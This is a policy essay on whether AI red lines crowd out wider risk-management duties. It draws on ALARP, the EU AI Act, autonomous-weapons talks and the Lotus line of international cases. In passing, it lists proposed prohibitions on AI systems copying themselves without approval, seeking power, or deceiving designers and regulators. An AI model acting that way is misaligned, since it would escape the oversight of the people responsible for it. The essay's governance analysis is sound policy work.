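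HSE's figures also suggest that industries don't have to end up at the limit. In the year to 2000, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers and 1 in 13,000 workers in agriculture and forestry died at work, compared with a limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE remarks that the limits "rarely bite". Proponents can fairly cite this, but it is weaker evidence for ALARP than it looks, because HSE derived the limits from the activities that are hardest to control. Most industries might have stayed well below them even without the ALARP duty. Testing whether the duty made a difference would require comparing Britain with a country that had similar limits but no duty to reduce risk below them.

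The scheme would be hard to apply to AI. The calculation for the chemical plant depends on knowing that the chance of an explosion is about 1 in 100,000. Nobody can estimate with similar confidence how likely a new AI model is to help someone build a weapon. HSE handles most everyday hazards without such calculations, by expecting operators to follow established good practice. An AI regulator could do the same, though good practice in AI is much less settled than in mining or construction.

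The duty would also need a regulator with the power to say no. British nuclear operators have to submit safety cases to a government office, which judges whether they have reduced risks far enough. Behrens and Özcan found that AI companies mostly governed themselves through voluntary commitments. If a company decides for itself which safeguards are reasonably practicable, the duty may require little beyond what the company already planned to do.

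A duty can also apply below a red line that has no numerical threshold. If governments prohibited AI systems from launching nuclear weapons, a wider duty could require armed forces to make sure officers don't simply approve whatever an advisory system suggests, for example by giving them enough time to check its recommendations.

### Thresholds that trigger duties

A middle position reserves bans for a few dangers and uses most thresholds to trigger extra duties. Raman and colleagues base the choice on the type of harm. They think that if researchers can reliably measure how much a model helps people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, governments could set a strict capability level at which development or deployment has to stop. For misinformation, which builds up gradually and depends on how people use a model, they suggest restricting some uses, or requiring better safeguards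 whenever the risk rises substantially, instead of halting development.

Proponents would also set thresholds well short of the danger they have in mind. A developer can't take back a model that anyone can download, so for these models they suggest a threshold as low as halfway to the ability of a human expert. They also want a margin for uncertain measurements. Suppose the threshold is a 10% improvement in novices' success at a dangerous task, and a trial finds an improvement of 8%, with a plausible range of 4% to 12%. The average is below the threshold, but the top of the range is above it, so the developer should run a larger trial.

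Raman and colleagues warn against judging each new model only against models already available. If every release can be slightly more dangerous than the one before, the total risk can grow very large without any single release looking reckless. A fixed line doesn't move when competitors release a more dangerous model, which is a reason to keep some fixed prohibitions even in a system made up mainly of triggers.

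A system of this kind can require a halt even when the risk is below the level that regulators consider unacceptable. Raman and colleagues quote a December 2024 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers were to say when they would stop for lack of adequate safeguards, including safeguards for "appropriately mitigating risk that is below an unacceptable level". Under such a rule, a developer couldn't answer every criticism by saying that its risk was below that level. But it might stay just below a trigger to avoid the duties that come with it.

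### What AI researchers told interviewers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers to be interviewed and asked 25 of them about red lines in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. The interviewers found them through published papers, conference workshops, personal contacts and recommendations, so the sample isn't representative of the field. The interviewers asked specifically about AI systems that automate AI research, which 20 of the 25 considered one of the most severe and urgent risks.

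The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments. That response could be a ban or the kind of duty that Raman and colleagues propose. Even with this loose definition, the researchers disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, and supporters saw problems too.

One problem was that red lines are hard to define. A precise limit, such as a score on a particular test, may have little to do with the underlying danger, while a vague one is hard to measure. Several interviewees doubted that anyone could verify compliance without intrusive surveillance. Others worried that a line drawn too early could block useful research and one drawn too late would be useless. One researcher at a leading company thought any capability threshold chosen now would look "pretty silly" in hindsight. A former company researcher called red lines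 "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which is close to the proponents' own argument for a clear point of refusal.

The interviewees did not include the ceiling effect among the main problems they raised. This is only weak evidence against it, because the interviewers asked about red lines in general and didn't put this objection to anyone. The doubts about definition and timing apply to trigger thresholds as much as to bans.

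Field and colleagues report that almost all the interviewees favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reporting on how far companies have automated their research. Only five clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds, and a researcher could reasonably want both. Half of the 20 who gave a clear view on deployment expected companies to keep AI systems that can do this research for internal use. If they are right, outsiders would need mandatory reporting to find out whether a company had crossed a red line.

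## Whether red-line proposals include duties below the line

Proponents say they want red lines on top of wider risk management, so the texts they have written, signed or cited should include both. Most include duties of some kind, but many of those duties exist only to catch someone crossing the line. Similarly, a speed camera has no effect on a driver who passes a school at the speed limit on an icy morning. To address the ceiling effect, proponents also need rules for conduct that is risky but stays short of the line.

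### What campaigners and scientists ask for

The signed text of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is only a few paragraphs long. Its signatories ask governments for clear prohibitions, enforcement, and shared thresholds to which "all advanced AI providers" would be accountable. The text includes no duty to assess, monitor or reduce risks that fall short of a red line. The closest it comes is a call for red lines to "build upon and enforce existing global frameworks", some of which contain wider duties.

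The organisers go further in their answers to common questions, where they say national governments would license advanced AI systems, audit their safety and punish violations severely. Audits could cover any kind of risk, but the organisers mention audits and licences only when explaining who would enforce the red lines. They clearly ask for more in their example about children. They want a children's rights assessment before the release of any AI system meant for children, and continuous monitoring afterwards, because the harms are "cumulative and may not be immediately visible". Both requirements would apply even to a children's chatbot that crossed no red line.

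The signatories haven't necessarily agreed to any of it, since the organisers warn that their answers may not reflect each signatory's views. A short appeal has to leave things out, and each extra duty would probably have put off some signatories. Still, a treaty based on the Call alone would contain only a list of prohibitions and a way of policing them.

In 2024 the scientists at IDAIS drew five red lines. The first four prohibit an AI system from copying or improving itself without approval, unduly increasing its own power, substantially helping anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or carrying out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. The fifth prohibits deception, but only of designers or regulators about the other four, so a chatbot that lies to customers about a refund policy is below the line.

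Most of the duties in the IDAIS statement help to enforce these prohibitions. Developers would have to demonstrate that their systems won't cross the lines, and countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. The scientists also make a broader request, that developers and government funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. A company with a $3 billion AI research budget would be expected to spend at least $1 billion on safety even if none of its systems came near a red line, though it could spend all of that on making sure its systems don't violate the five prohibitions.

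The Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the law held in London in December 2025, produced the fullest set of wider duties. The Future Society describes a closed session where 76 experts discussed what governments should forbid and what else they should require. The proposed red lines included AI systems that encourage self-harm, systems with superhuman powers of persuasion, and systems that update themselves in real time. For any system with a large user base, participants also wanted continuous monitoring after release, automatic incident reporting, and periodic "health checks" by outsiders. They reasoned that testing before release isn't enough, because psychological harm builds up over many conversations and a model's behaviour can change after release. These duties would also apply to the companion chatbot if it had enough users.

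One recommendation, on loss of control, fits the critics' case better. The report says a "primary role for regulators" should be to measure whether companies follow their own published safety policies. Companies would then have to respect limits they had set themselves, which is the arrangement Khlaaf and Myers West object to. The Future Society notes that participants did not reach full consensus on these ideas.

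### What companies and governments have promised

At the 2024 Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement, and 16 AI developers signed separate safety commitments (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*). Besides naming thresholds for intolerable risk, the developers promised to assess their models' risks and explain how they would stay below those thresholds. If a company can't keep a model's risk below its own threshold, it is not supposed to develop or deploy the model.

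The Seoul commitments consist mostly of duties and forbid no particular use or behaviour. Their weakness is that each company chooses its own threshold and nobody can force it to keep its commitments. Jackson and colleagues add that the commitments leave the method of risk assessment largely undefined, so a developer could comply by doing either a careful assessment or a superficial one.

The Global Call's organisers cite company safety frameworks as early red lines. They quote OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of models with critical cyber capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. This is a threshold rather than a red line, because development can resume once the safeguards are specified.

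The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024, also favours duties over prohibitions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the only binding international treaty on AI. States that ratify it must assess and manage AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention leaves each state to consider whether it needs any bans.

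When governments negotiated a binding treaty, they agreed on general duties and left out the red lines, which counts against the idea that they always turn to prohibitions first and neglect the rest. But the duties are very general. Schwab and colleagues point out that the convention mentions neither loss of control nor AI assistance with weapons of mass destruction, and that countries took on no obligations specific to the most general models by signing it.

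### Two tiers for autonomous weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has the clearest proposal for combining red lines with duties below them. In 2021 it recommended that states prohibit some autonomous weapons and strictly regulate all the others, according to its *Autonomous weapons*.

ICRC (2026) proposes both prohibitions and limits on the weapons that remain legal. States would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those designed or used to target people directly. Every other autonomous weapon would face limits on its targets and on how long, how widely and on what scale it could operate. Armed forces could use it only where no civilians were present, and a human would have to supervise it and be able to switch it off. A warship's system for automatically shooting down incoming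 missiles would probably escape the prohibitions, but the navy would still have to follow these rules when using it.

States have discussed such rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that are indiscriminate or cause excessive injury. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2026), a draft by the convention's expert group, prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or can't comply with the laws of war. Those laws already forbid such weapons, so the prohibition would have changed little. The ICRC thought a later version gave states enough to start negotiations, but recommended also prohibiting weapons that target people.

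The experts adopted a non-binding report in early September 2026. Their definition covers systems "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and killing without a human operator intervening. EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that, read literally, this could include individual sensors in a network just because they can contribute to an attack. A broad definition would matter most for the second tier, since its restrictions on "all other" autonomous weapons apply only to systems that meet the definition.

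But the experts' report lost much of what such restrictions would need. Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The report also dropped references to design and development. A traceability rule, which would help investigators find out why a weapon fired, could apply to lawful weapons as well as prohibited ones. The experts kept restrictions on systems that can't comply with the law, and a statement that compliance requires human judgement and control.

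At this stage of the bargaining, several wider safeguards disappeared while restrictions on already unlawful weapons survived, roughly as critics would predict. But the prohibitions don't seem to have caused this. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States and Russia preferred national guidelines to any binding international rules.

In November the CCW's review conference dropped the prohibitions too, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a campaigning newsletter's account. A clear majority had earlier supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but the conference worked by consensus. At around two in the morning on the final night, delegates were still considering a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected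 to both phrases, and both had been removed by half past three.

Neither tier of the two-tier plan is in place yet. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was still possible.

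### The EU's bans and its postponed duties

The EU's AI Act is the best existing test of the proponents' reply, because legislators put prohibitions and wider duties into the same law. Article 5 originally prohibited eight practices, several of them with conditions or exceptions:

- manipulating people in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty with similar results
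- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality alone
- building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or political opinions
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with exceptions

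The next tier is "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Their providers have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Some other systems only have to be transparent, so a chatbot, for instance, has to tell people they are talking to an AI. Most remaining uses face few new duties.

General-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, have had separate rules since August 2025. The strictest are for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer has to test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer also has to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These duties apply even if the model isn't on the prohibited list, and Schwab and colleagues note that developers can be fined for failing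 to meet them.

The duties have gaps. Developers must report incidents "without undue delay", but the Act sets no deadline, and it doesn't require an outsider to do the testing. A 2025 Code of Practice adds some detail, but it binds only the companies that sign it. They agree to estimate and model systemic risks, including major accidents and loss of control, and in some circumstances not to proceed. Jackson and colleagues add that the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that experts don't agree on what those are.

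The EU's main duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start in August 2026, with some following a year later. In July 2026, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The same law added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026.

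The original bans have applied since February 2025, and the gap between them and the main high-risk duties has grown from 18 months to 34. Until those duties apply, an employer may not use AI to read its staff's emotions, but the provider of its recruitment software doesn't yet have to meet the Act's standards for high-risk systems. Data protection and discrimination law still apply to that software.

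In 2026 the EU added prohibitions while postponing duties, which supports part of the critics' case. Wider duties can stop companies from drifting up to the line, as proponents expect, only once those duties apply. Until then, proponents can cite the high-risk tier as a good design but not as one that has worked.

It is much harder to show that the bans caused the delay. Legislators enacted the bans and the duties together in 2024, so the bans didn't use up the political effort needed to pass the duties. The original schedule also had the bans take effect first, presumably because a company can stop scraping photographs of faces much faster than it can set up a system for managing risk. The high-risk duties would probably cost many companies more than the bans do, which gives them a reason to seek a delay even without the bans. To blame the bans, critics would need evidence that officials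 treated them as a substitute for the duties, for example by citing them to justify the postponement.

The duties for general-purpose models also count against the critics' argument. They came into force only six months after the first bans, and the Omnibus kept the main ones. But it did make it harder to turn the Code into a compulsory one. Schwab and colleagues report that it removed the European Commission's power to give a code general validity, which could have extended the Code to companies that had not signed it.

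The table compares the texts. Under "below the line" it includes duties that could reduce harm even if nobody crosses a red line.

| Text | What it prohibits | What it requires below the line | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call, signed text | Red lines that governments would choose | Nothing specific | None |
| Global Call, organisers' answers | Ten examples | Child-rights assessments and monitoring; perhaps wider audits | None |
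| IDAIS statement | Five AI behaviours | Registration of powerful models; a third of research budgets for safety | None |
| Athens Roundtable report | Superhuman persuasion, self-modification and others | Monitoring, incident reporting and outside checks after release | None |
| Seoul commitments | Models whose risks a company can't keep below its own threshold | Risk assessment and safeguards | Voluntary |
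| Council of Europe convention | Nothing directly | Management of risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binds states that ratify it |
| ICRC weapons proposal | Unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people | Limits on targets, area, duration and situation; human supervision | None |
| CCW mandate of November 2026 | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Two-year process with the legal outcome open |
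| EU AI Act | Eight practices, plus the additions from December 2026 | Duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models | Binding; first bans and model duties in force, high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Proceeding in some circumstances | Estimation and modelling of systemic risk | Signatories only |

The EU's Act is the only text in the table that imposes both prohibitions and wider duties by law. The Athens Roundtable's proposals would do more than most to restrain a company below the line, but no company has to follow them. Proponents of red lines have asked for wider risk management, though some asked for very little of it in the documents governments are most likely to read.

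### What twenty jurisdictions have prohibited

Schwab and colleagues studied the rules of nineteen countries and territories and the EU itself. They chose places that host no frontier AI developer but have some influence over how people use AI. The sample includes Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. It excludes the United States and China, and all rules on defence and national security.

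Five researchers searched official sources between 8 June and 30 July 2026, using the same search terms for every jurisdiction. They found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, and recorded their provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. They also recorded when a completed search found no rule in one of these areas. AI tools helped extract much of the material, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. The study describes what the rules require and doesn't measure whether anyone obeys them.

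Of the 127 prohibitions the researchers counted, 90 concern a use of AI, 24 concern a capability (what a system can do, however people use it), and 13 concern a harmful outcome. About half of the prohibitions on uses are legally binding, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities.

According to Schwab and colleagues, this doesn't match the international debate, which focuses largely on dangerous capabilities and on requiring developers to prove before release that their models lack them. That contrast is somewhat overstated, since six of the Global Call's ten examples concern uses. It holds better for the most catastrophic risks. The researchers found one prohibition on helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive cyber capabilities. No prohibition in the sample was set to take effect at a defined capability threshold.

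National prohibitions are most common where an existing branch of law, such as criminal law or online safety, could already accommodate them. The EU's bans on scraping facial images and on some biometric surveillance form the largest group of binding AI prohibitions in the study, but they fall outside the six risk areas raised at every Global Call workshop. A treaty limited to those six areas would cover dangers that most countries have barely legislated on and leave out surveillance, where the EU has done the most.

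Many of the prohibitions would also be hard to enforce. More than half don't specify who should notice a breach, and this omission is more common among the strictest, with 27 of the 39 absolute prohibitions including no means of detection. Conditional bans are less likely to have this gap because they usually belong to regulatory systems that already have inspectors. This is another practical reason to build wider risk management alongside a red line, since the officials who oversee lawful systems may be the ones who notice an unlawful one.

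Duties below the line are common in the sample but mostly weak. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one provision on assessing systemic risk, but only four have a binding one. Of 136 provisions on evaluating AI systems or checking claims about them, six are binding, and 90 allow or require organisations to assess themselves. Fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions require anyone to share the results with a named authority.

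The study shows no tendency for jurisdictions with more prohibitions to have fewer duties, though one might be expected if prohibitions crowded out other rules. The EU has 29 of the 127 prohibitions and is the only jurisdiction whose general (not sector-specific) AI laws are binding in all four areas. Brazil has 14 prohibitions, and a binding resolution there requires courts to assess the AI they use, submit those assessments to audit, and report incidents. Peru and Switzerland look more like what critics fear, with a few prohibitions and nothing in the other three areas. South Africa has no relevant rules, while Nigeria has drafted duties on assessment and evaluation without any prohibitions.

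The comparison can't rule out a ceiling effect. Governments that like regulating may produce more of every kind of rule, which would hide any tendency of one kind to displace another. Peru and Switzerland might also have passed nothing if they hadn't passed their prohibitions, in which case the bans didn't displace other rules.

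## Whether the law treats what is not prohibited as permitted

Peru and Switzerland have prohibited a few uses of AI without imposing the wider duties that Schwab and colleagues looked for. A critic of red lines would expect companies there to treat everything else as approved. Whether a court would agree depends on how it interprets a gap in the law. International lawyers have argued about how to interpret such gaps since the Lotus case, which arose from a shipwreck in 1926.

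### The Lotus case

On 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish collier, the *Boz-Kourt*, off Lesbos. The collier's boiler exploded and tore the ship in half (Aksünger, 2022). Eight Turkish people died. The *Lotus* rescued ten others and continued to Istanbul, where the police arrested Lieutenant Demons, its officer on watch during the collision, and the collier's captain. A Turkish court sentenced Demons to eighty days in prison and a small fine, and gave the captain a slightly heavier sentence.

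France objected that only its own courts could try a French officer for a collision on the high seas. The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, then the world court, and asked whether Turkey had "acted in conflict with the principles of international law". France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule giving it jurisdiction. Turkey replied that it had jurisdiction unless a rule took it away.

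In 1927 the judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The court reasoned that international law comes from the free will of independent states, as expressed in treaties or in customs that they accept as law. It wrote, "Restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed." Lawyers drew a rule from this passage, known as the Lotus principle, that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit.

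Just after that sentence, the court limited the principle by applying the opposite presumption to a state acting on another state's territory, which it may do only if some rule allows it. Turkish police could arrest Demons in Istanbul but not in Marseille. Judge Loder, dissenting, thought that a state's criminal law also could not reach an offence that a foreigner committed on foreign territory.

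The court did write that if states' practice showed no prohibition on prosecutions after collisions at sea, this would be "tantamount to a special permissive rule". Critics of red lines could quote that phrase, but the court would have drawn that conclusion from what states had done in similar cases, which is much stronger evidence of permission than a gap in a treaty.

France also relied on the history of the 1923 Lausanne convention, which governed Turkey's jurisdiction over foreigners. Turkey had proposed an amendment to extend its jurisdiction to crimes committed in other countries, and the other governments rejected it. The court pointed out that the drafters had also discarded a text limiting Turkey to crimes committed on its own soil, so the record could equally be evidence that they wanted no limit. The negotiators of an AI treaty will also reject many proposals, and lawyers who later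 treat each rejection as a decision to permit something could make the same mistake.

States eventually agreed on a rule that removed the freedom Turkey had relied on in 1927. Under the modern law of the sea, only the ship's flag state or the accused person's own country may prosecute after a collision on the high seas.

### Nuclear weapons and partial bans

In the 1990s the UN General Assembly asked whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was "in any circumstance permitted under international law". Some governments objected to the word "permitted". They cited the *Lotus* judgment to argue that states could use nuclear weapons unless someone identified a rule against it. Others replied that the judgment was outdated or irrelevant.

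The International Court of Justice (1996) avoided this argument. The nuclear powers had accepted, or had not disputed, that the laws of war restricted them, so the judges thought it made little difference who had the burden of proof. But they adopted something close to the Lotus principle for weapons. They found that no rule requires a weapon to be authorised before it is legal, and that states make particular weapons illegal by prohibiting them.

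Some areas of law presume that conduct is prohibited unless an exception permits it. The UN Charter, for example, generally prohibits states from using force against each other, with exceptions such as self-defence. A treaty about AI in weapons, by contrast, would belong to a field where anything not prohibited is presumed lawful, subject to the general laws of war.

The judges also considered an argument similar to the critics' legal claim. By 1996 governments had agreed to several partial limits on nuclear weapons, including treaties that kept them out of Latin America and the South Pacific. Those who thought nuclear weapons could be legal argued that because the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted that five states possessed them, it also recognised that those states might sometimes use them. Opponents thought the growing number of limits showed that a complete prohibition was emerging. The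 court said these treaties might foreshadow a general prohibition but did not amount to one.

The negotiators of a 1977 protocol on the conduct of war left nuclear weapons aside. The International Court of Justice said this omission "does not permit the drawing of any legal conclusions" about the use of such weapons. The same reasoning is a good answer to anyone who claims that an AI treaty authorises whatever it leaves out.

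However, the court gave some weight to what governments had said openly. When the nuclear powers signed protocols to the regional treaties, they reserved the right to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances, and the other parties did not object. The court mentioned these reservations in explaining why it couldn't decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons if its survival was at stake. A government could similarly sign an AI red line while declaring that it considers a milder version of the same system lawful, and governments that disagree would be wise to object at once.

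The judges agreed unanimously that no rule specifically authorised nuclear weapons, and by eleven votes to three that no rule prohibited them completely. Their main conclusion was that using nuclear weapons would generally break the laws of war, but that they could not say whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence. They split seven to seven on this conclusion, which passed on the president's casting vote.

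The majority had said that legality does not depend on authorisation, but *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* argued that, at least in a case of this kind, a state acts unlawfully unless international law authorises the act, and that "the mere absence of prohibition is not enough". If courts took the dissent's view of AI systems that could cause a comparable catastrophe, the critics' legal worry would disappear for those systems, because leaving one off a list of prohibitions would no longer help anyone defend it.

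### Kosovo and Judge Simma's objection

After Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the declaration was "in accordance with international law". In *Unilateral Declaration of Independence (Advisory Opinion)* (2010), the court took the question to be only whether any rule prohibited the declaration, and concluded that it had not violated international law. The court also noted that an act can comply with the law without being the exercise of a right. Other people have to respect a right, but someone who has merely broken no rule can't demand that others approve of the act or promise never to prohibit it.

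In *Declaration of Judge Simma* (2010), Simma agreed with the court's answer but thought the court had taken an "old, tired view of international law" by inferring that an act is permitted because it is not prohibited. He wrote that this approach gives everything not expressly prohibited "the same colour of legality", whereas the law might consider some acts desirable, others permissible and others merely tolerable. He thought the law could also be deliberately silent, because states have not yet regulated a subject or never will.

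This is close to what critics of AI red lines fear. Suppose one companion chatbot has passed a regulator's thorough review, and no regulator has ever looked at another. Both are lawful if neither crosses a red line, and the maker of the unexamined one would like customers to see no difference. Simma's scale explains what is wrong with that, but he was criticising the court's reasoning, and the court had not adopted the scale as a rule.

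### How far the principle reaches

According to Serdy (2026), the *Lotus* judgment meets "near-universal disapproval", although the International Court of Justice has never firmly disowned it. But *Might contain traces of Lotus* describes a recent trend among scholars towards appreciating the judgment more, and notes that two prominent international tribunals endorsed it within a year of each other. The tribunals were deciding disputes about jurisdiction at sea, so their endorsements are weak evidence for the much broader idea that states may do anything no treaty forbids.

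The original judgment offers some support for a narrower principle. The court said that international law exists to regulate relations between coexisting independent communities, or to help them achieve common aims. It protected Turkey's freedom because Turkey, like France, was one of those communities. It would be strange to use the same reasoning to defend a freedom that let one state endanger the others' existence.

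Even the broad reading gives the critics limited support. If states may do whatever international law does not prohibit, they could already do so before any red line existed. An AI system that advises generals on nuclear launch would have been lawful before a ban on AI control of nuclear weapons, and its status would be the same afterwards. The critics also need to show that states approve everything else when they prohibit some things. The Lotus principle doesn't imply this, and in 1996 the court declined to infer it from the 1977 protocol.

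### Other duties that still apply

When a treaty does not address something, the rest of international law also still applies. In war, the best-known safeguard is the Martens clause, first included in a treaty in 1899. Under the 1977 version, established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect soldiers and civilians in cases that no treaty covers.

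In 1996, the International Court of Justice called this clause an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology. The court cited it as confirmation that the laws of war apply to nuclear weapons, even though governments had written most of those laws before such weapons existed. It added that the same principles cover future weapons, which would include autonomous ones. But the clause doesn't apply to chatbots or social scoring in peacetime, and it doesn't always decide a case, since the judges relied on it and still couldn't answer the hardest part of the question before them.

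States also have a duty of due diligence, which means taking reasonable care to prevent activities under their control from seriously harming other states. The 1996 opinion recognised a general obligation to ensure that such activities respect the environment of other states. The idea extends beyond pollution. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, killing 44 sailors. The relevant treaty on mines applied only in wartime, and the two countries were at peace. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the court nevertheless held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had given no warning. The court relied on "elementary considerations of humanity" and on every state's duty not to knowingly let its territory be used to violate the rights of others.

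An AI treaty might likewise omit a dangerous practice. If a government knew that a company on its territory was about to release a system that would probably disable hospitals abroad, it couldn't defend doing nothing just by saying that no red line covered the release. But the duty requires only reasonable care, so a government may not be responsible for harm it couldn't have foreseen or prevented. Lawyers would also have to work out what reasonable care means for a technology whose developers often can't predict how it will behave.

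Human rights law can also apply to conduct that stops short of a red line. In 1996 the International Court of Justice held that the right not to be arbitrarily killed, protected by the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, continues in wartime, although the laws of war determine which killings are arbitrary. The covenant also protects people against arbitrary interference with their privacy. A police force that kept its facial recognition just narrow enough to escape a ban on mass surveillance would still have to justify watching the people it watched. How much this helps those people depends on whether their country has accepted the covenant and whether its courts enforce it.

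### AI that only advises on a nuclear launch

Suppose governments agree that no state may give an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons. One of them then installs a system that analyses radar and satellite data, estimates whether an attack has begun, and recommends a response. An officer has six minutes to accept or reject the recommendation.

On the broad reading of *Lotus*, the state doesn't need a rule that allows its advisory system. Its lawyers can say that the treaty prohibits giving AI the authority to launch, and that only the officer has that authority. They might add that the negotiators knew about advisory systems and chose not to prohibit them.

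A lawyer who prefers Simma's approach would agree that the treaty doesn't expressly prohibit advice, but would deny that this amounts to approval. Any launch must still comply with the laws of war, including their protection of civilians. The state might also have to show that it had taken reasonable care to prevent a false alarm from devastating another country. Whether the advisory system is lawful would depend on these other rules.

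The two approaches therefore give different answers about what the state has to justify, but neither makes AI advice illegal in itself. The treaty's own wording might still rule out some uses of it, since states have to perform treaties in good faith, as the 1996 opinion emphasised. Suppose that in every drill officers approved whatever the system recommended, even when instructors had fed it false data, and that the officers had no other source of information. Another state could then reasonably argue that the AI system had in practice been given authority to launch. This argument concerns the meaning of "authority", so it doesn't depend on what silence means.

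Negotiators could avoid the dispute by specifying how much time and independent information the officer must have. Even then, a ban on AI control would not cover a system whose human supervisor really was in charge, and good advice from that system might still make commanders overconfident or speed up a crisis.

### A clause to block the inference

Lawyers can stop people from treating silence as approval by adding a savings clause, a provision that keeps other law in force. The Martens clause is one model. A version for an AI treaty might read:

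> This treaty prohibits only the uses and behaviours of AI that it lists. Leaving something off the list does not make it lawful, safe or acceptable. States keep all their other duties under international law, and any state may adopt stricter rules. Rejecting a proposed ban does not mean that negotiators approved of what it would have banned.

The second sentence counters the chatbot maker's claim that governments considered manipulation and approved everything short of the line. The third protects existing duties, such as due diligence, and prevents the treaty from barring stricter national laws. The last sentence addresses the kind of argument France tried in 1927.

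The EU's AI Act already contains a narrower clause of this kind, in the same article as its red lines. Under that clause, the red lines do not affect prohibitions in other EU law. An AI practice that is not on the list can therefore still be illegal under data protection or discrimination law.

A savings clause can't create a duty that doesn't exist elsewhere. If no other rule restricts AI advice on nuclear launch, that advice remains lawful however well the clause is drafted. The clause also wouldn't directly stop a company from advertising that its product crosses no red lines, since a treaty binds the states that join it, and national law would have to deal with the advertisement. But negotiators would need to add only a few sentences, and the clause would remove the best legal argument for treating the list of prohibitions as a list of everything that matters.

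### Compliance as a defence in court

The Lotus principle applies to states. Companies have to obey national law, under which they can be liable for careless conduct that no statute specifically prohibits.

In March 1928, a gale sank two coal barges that tugboats were towing up the American east coast. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed weather reports that had led other tugs to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied receivers at the time. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a federal appeals court held in 1932 that the tugs' owners were liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand wrote that some precautions are so necessary that an entire industry's failure to take them is no excuse.

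The case is mainly about industry custom, but it also involved a gap in a statute. The law required certain ships to carry radio transmitters. Hand thought this had no bearing on whether the tugs' owners had been careful, because transmitters are for calling for help and the captains had needed to hear the forecast.

According to the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, complying with a statute is evidence of reasonable care, but a court can still find someone negligent if a reasonable person would have done more. The maker of the companion chatbot could therefore prove that its product was not superhumanly persuasive and still lose a lawsuit. A jury might decide that a careful company would have noticed a lonely customer spending his savings and limited his purchases.

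Compliance may still help the company in practice. Jurors could be impressed that it passed a demanding government test, and a customer who lost only a little money might never sue. But ordinary negligence law gives developers a reason to be careful below a red line, as long as the legislature leaves that law in place.

### When a legal minimum becomes a maximum

A legislature can bar anyone from applying stricter rules than its own. The EU does this through harmonisation, which replaces different national rules with common ones so that companies can sell the same product in every member state. According to the first recital of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, national governments may restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems only if the Act explicitly authorises the restriction.

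The final Act explicitly lets member states restrict remote biometric identification further than it does, and give workers more protection when their employers use AI. It has no explicit exception for a national ban on milder companion chatbots, so a company could challenge such a ban by claiming that the Act already settles which manipulative systems are illegal. The EU's prohibition on manipulation could then stop member states from banning milder forms of it, much as Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned when they read the first draft.

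This is more awkward now that the EU has postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027. If a government wanted to regulate recruitment software before then, a company might argue that the EU had already decided what the rules should be and when they should begin.

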